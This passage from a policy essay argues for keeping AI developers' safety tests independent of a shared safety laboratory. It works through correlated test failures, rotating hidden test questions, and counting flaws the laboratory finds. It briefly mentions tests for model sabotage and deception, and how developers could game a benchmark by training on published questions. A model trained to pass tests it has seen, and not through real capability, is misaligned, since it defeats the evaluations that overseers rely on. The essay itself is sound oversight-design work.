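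Until 2024, American antitrust guidelines allowed joint research to qualify for a "safety zone" if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it, as Felstead notes. The antitrust agencies wanted to preserve competition, but three would also be a reasonable minimum for independent versions of an important safety test. If fewer than three developers still had their own test for sabotage, for example, the laboratory should treat that as a warning.

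### When everybody makes the same mistake

A developer that relies on the laboratory's test alone may miss flaws that its own test would have caught. Suppose the two tests each miss a certain flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the developer drops its own test because the laboratory's is free, the chance of missing the flaw rises to 20 percent.

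The difference is much larger across the industry. Suppose five developers' models all have the flaw. If each developer uses its own independent test, all five miss it 0.032 percent of the time (0.2⁵). If they all rely on the laboratory's test, all five miss it 20 percent of the time. The table also shows the results if the laboratory's test misses the flaw only 5 percent of the time.

| Tests in use | One particular developer misses the flaw | All five miss it |
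|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own | 20% | 0.032% |
| The laboratory's only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 4% | 0.0064% |
| A better laboratory test only | 5% | 5% |
| A better laboratory test and each developer's own | 1% | 0.0016% |

If the tests are equally good, an average of one in five developers will miss the flaw whether they use five separate tests or share one. But with separate tests, somebody will almost certainly find the flaw and can warn the others. With a single test, there is a one-in-five chance that nobody finds it and every leading model goes on sale with the same fault, leaving customers no safer rival to switch to.

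A better laboratory test makes it harder to decide whether developers should keep their own. A developer that replaces its own test with one that misses only 5 percent of flaws becomes safer, and it may see no reason to pay for both. But if every developer does this, the chance that they all miss a given flaw rises from 0.032 percent to 5 percent. This is acceptable only if a failure at every company is not much worse than scattered failures at a few. For flaws that could cause a catastrophe, developers should keep both tests.

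These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but real tests won't be fully independent, because researchers read the same papers, move between companies and use similar models as graders. Suppose that no existing test can detect 10 percent of flaws, and that each test misses one-ninth of the rest. Each test still misses 20 percent of flaws overall, but two tests together miss about 11 percent, instead of the 4 percent expected if they were independent. Five tests still miss just over 10 percent. Adding more tests of the same kind would barely help, so the laboratory would do better to spend the money on a different method, such as examining a model's activations instead of its answers.

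### Keeping the checks independent

The most direct remedy is for developers to keep their own safety teams, although this means paying for some work twice. Suppose a company's test costs $2 million a year and the company has one serious flaw a year to find. Running this test in addition to the laboratory's test lowers the chance of missing the flaw by 16 percentage points, so it is worth the money if the flaw would do more than $12.5 million of harm. Because much of that harm may fall on outsiders, the company could still decide to save the $2 million. The laboratory could refuse to give its tools to companies that cut their teams, but that would make their models even less safe. Publishing which companies still run their own tests would be better.

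Hiding test questions keeps developers from training on them only if the laboratory regularly replaces the questions, because each test can leave them in the developer's records. If the laboratory has 1,000 questions that cost $500 each to write and check, replacing a quarter of them every six months costs $250,000 a year. It can publish the retired questions so that outsiders can judge their quality. If a model then scores 90 percent on the published questions and 70 percent on equally hard hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published set.

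Outsiders cannot find mistakes in test questions they cannot see. A second laboratory with its own hidden questions would provide a check. A small one might cost another $30 million a year, and it would compete with the first for scarce researchers. It would also have to choose its methods before seeing the first laboratory's results. UK AISI and CAISI could partly fill this role for each other, but they would have to plan and run some of their tests separately.

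The two laboratories could measure how independent their checks are. A third party would plant 50 flaws in open models and ask each laboratory to find them. If each missed ten and their errors were independent, about two flaws would escape both. If eight escaped both, the laboratories would be missing mostly the same flaws, and the second would add little. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so this exercise would be better for comparing the laboratories than for estimating how many natural flaws they miss.

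Publishing methods lets many more people look for errors, though it can also help attackers and make a test easier to cheat. For most research on open models, these risks are small and the laboratory should publish the code and data. It may have to delay publishing work on unreleased models until the developer has fixed any flaws the work describes.

Publishing a result doesn't guarantee that anybody will check it. Irwin and Klenow's paper appeared in a leading economics journal, yet nobody exposed its errors until Flamm and Wang tried to repeat the work. Researchers get little credit for repeating somebody else's experiment, so the laboratory should pay them to do it. Setting aside 5 percent of a $130 million budget would provide $6.5 million a year for outside replication. An independent panel should choose which results to repeat, because the laboratory might pick the ones it was sure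 of.

### Measuring success

A laboratory should judge itself mainly by how many flaws it finds that developers had missed, rather than by its reports and software downloads, which are easy to count. To make this count credible, each developer would give a neutral party a sealed list of known flaws before the laboratory begins testing. Otherwise, a developer could claim that it had already known about an embarrassing flaw the laboratory found.

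Comparing the lists would also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose the developer knew of 40, the laboratory finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The developer knew of two-thirds of the flaws the laboratory found. If the two searches are independent, the developer should also have known of about two-thirds of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten are still undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the developer and the laboratory tend to find the same easy flaws, the true total will be higher than 60.

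The time developers take to fix flaws would show whether they act on the laboratory's reports. The average can mislead because it normally leaves out unfixed flaws. A company that takes a week to fix each of six flaws and ignores four others for a year would have an average of one week. The laboratory should also report the share of serious flaws still open after 90 days, and count a flaw as fixed only after it passes a retest.

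A good measure of the laboratory's research is how many of its results other people reproduce on rival models. If a method for detecting deception works on the model its inventors used but on none of the other four developers' models, it may be good science, but it has not yet helped the industry. The laboratory should publish failures as well as successes, so that developers don't waste months on a method that has already failed elsewhere.

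The laboratory should track what companies spend on safety, starting at least a year before it opens. Asking them would not be enough. When Irwin and Klenow asked SEMATECH's 14 current and past members how the consortium had affected their research spending, only five replied. Three reported no effect and two said they had been able to spend less. Developers could also inflate their figures by relabelling ordinary product work as safety. The access agreement should define what counts as safety spending and require each company to report it in confidence.

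Even with good figures, nobody could say precisely how much change the laboratory had caused. Economists could not settle the question with data on more than 70 semiconductor companies, and there are only a handful of frontier developers, all of which the laboratory would serve. Asking what each company had stopped doing would be more useful. A developer that closed its software group and moved the engineers to new safety tests would have used the laboratory well. If a developer had instead dismissed the people who looked for sabotage, the laboratory should urge it to rehire them, even if its total safety spending had gone up.
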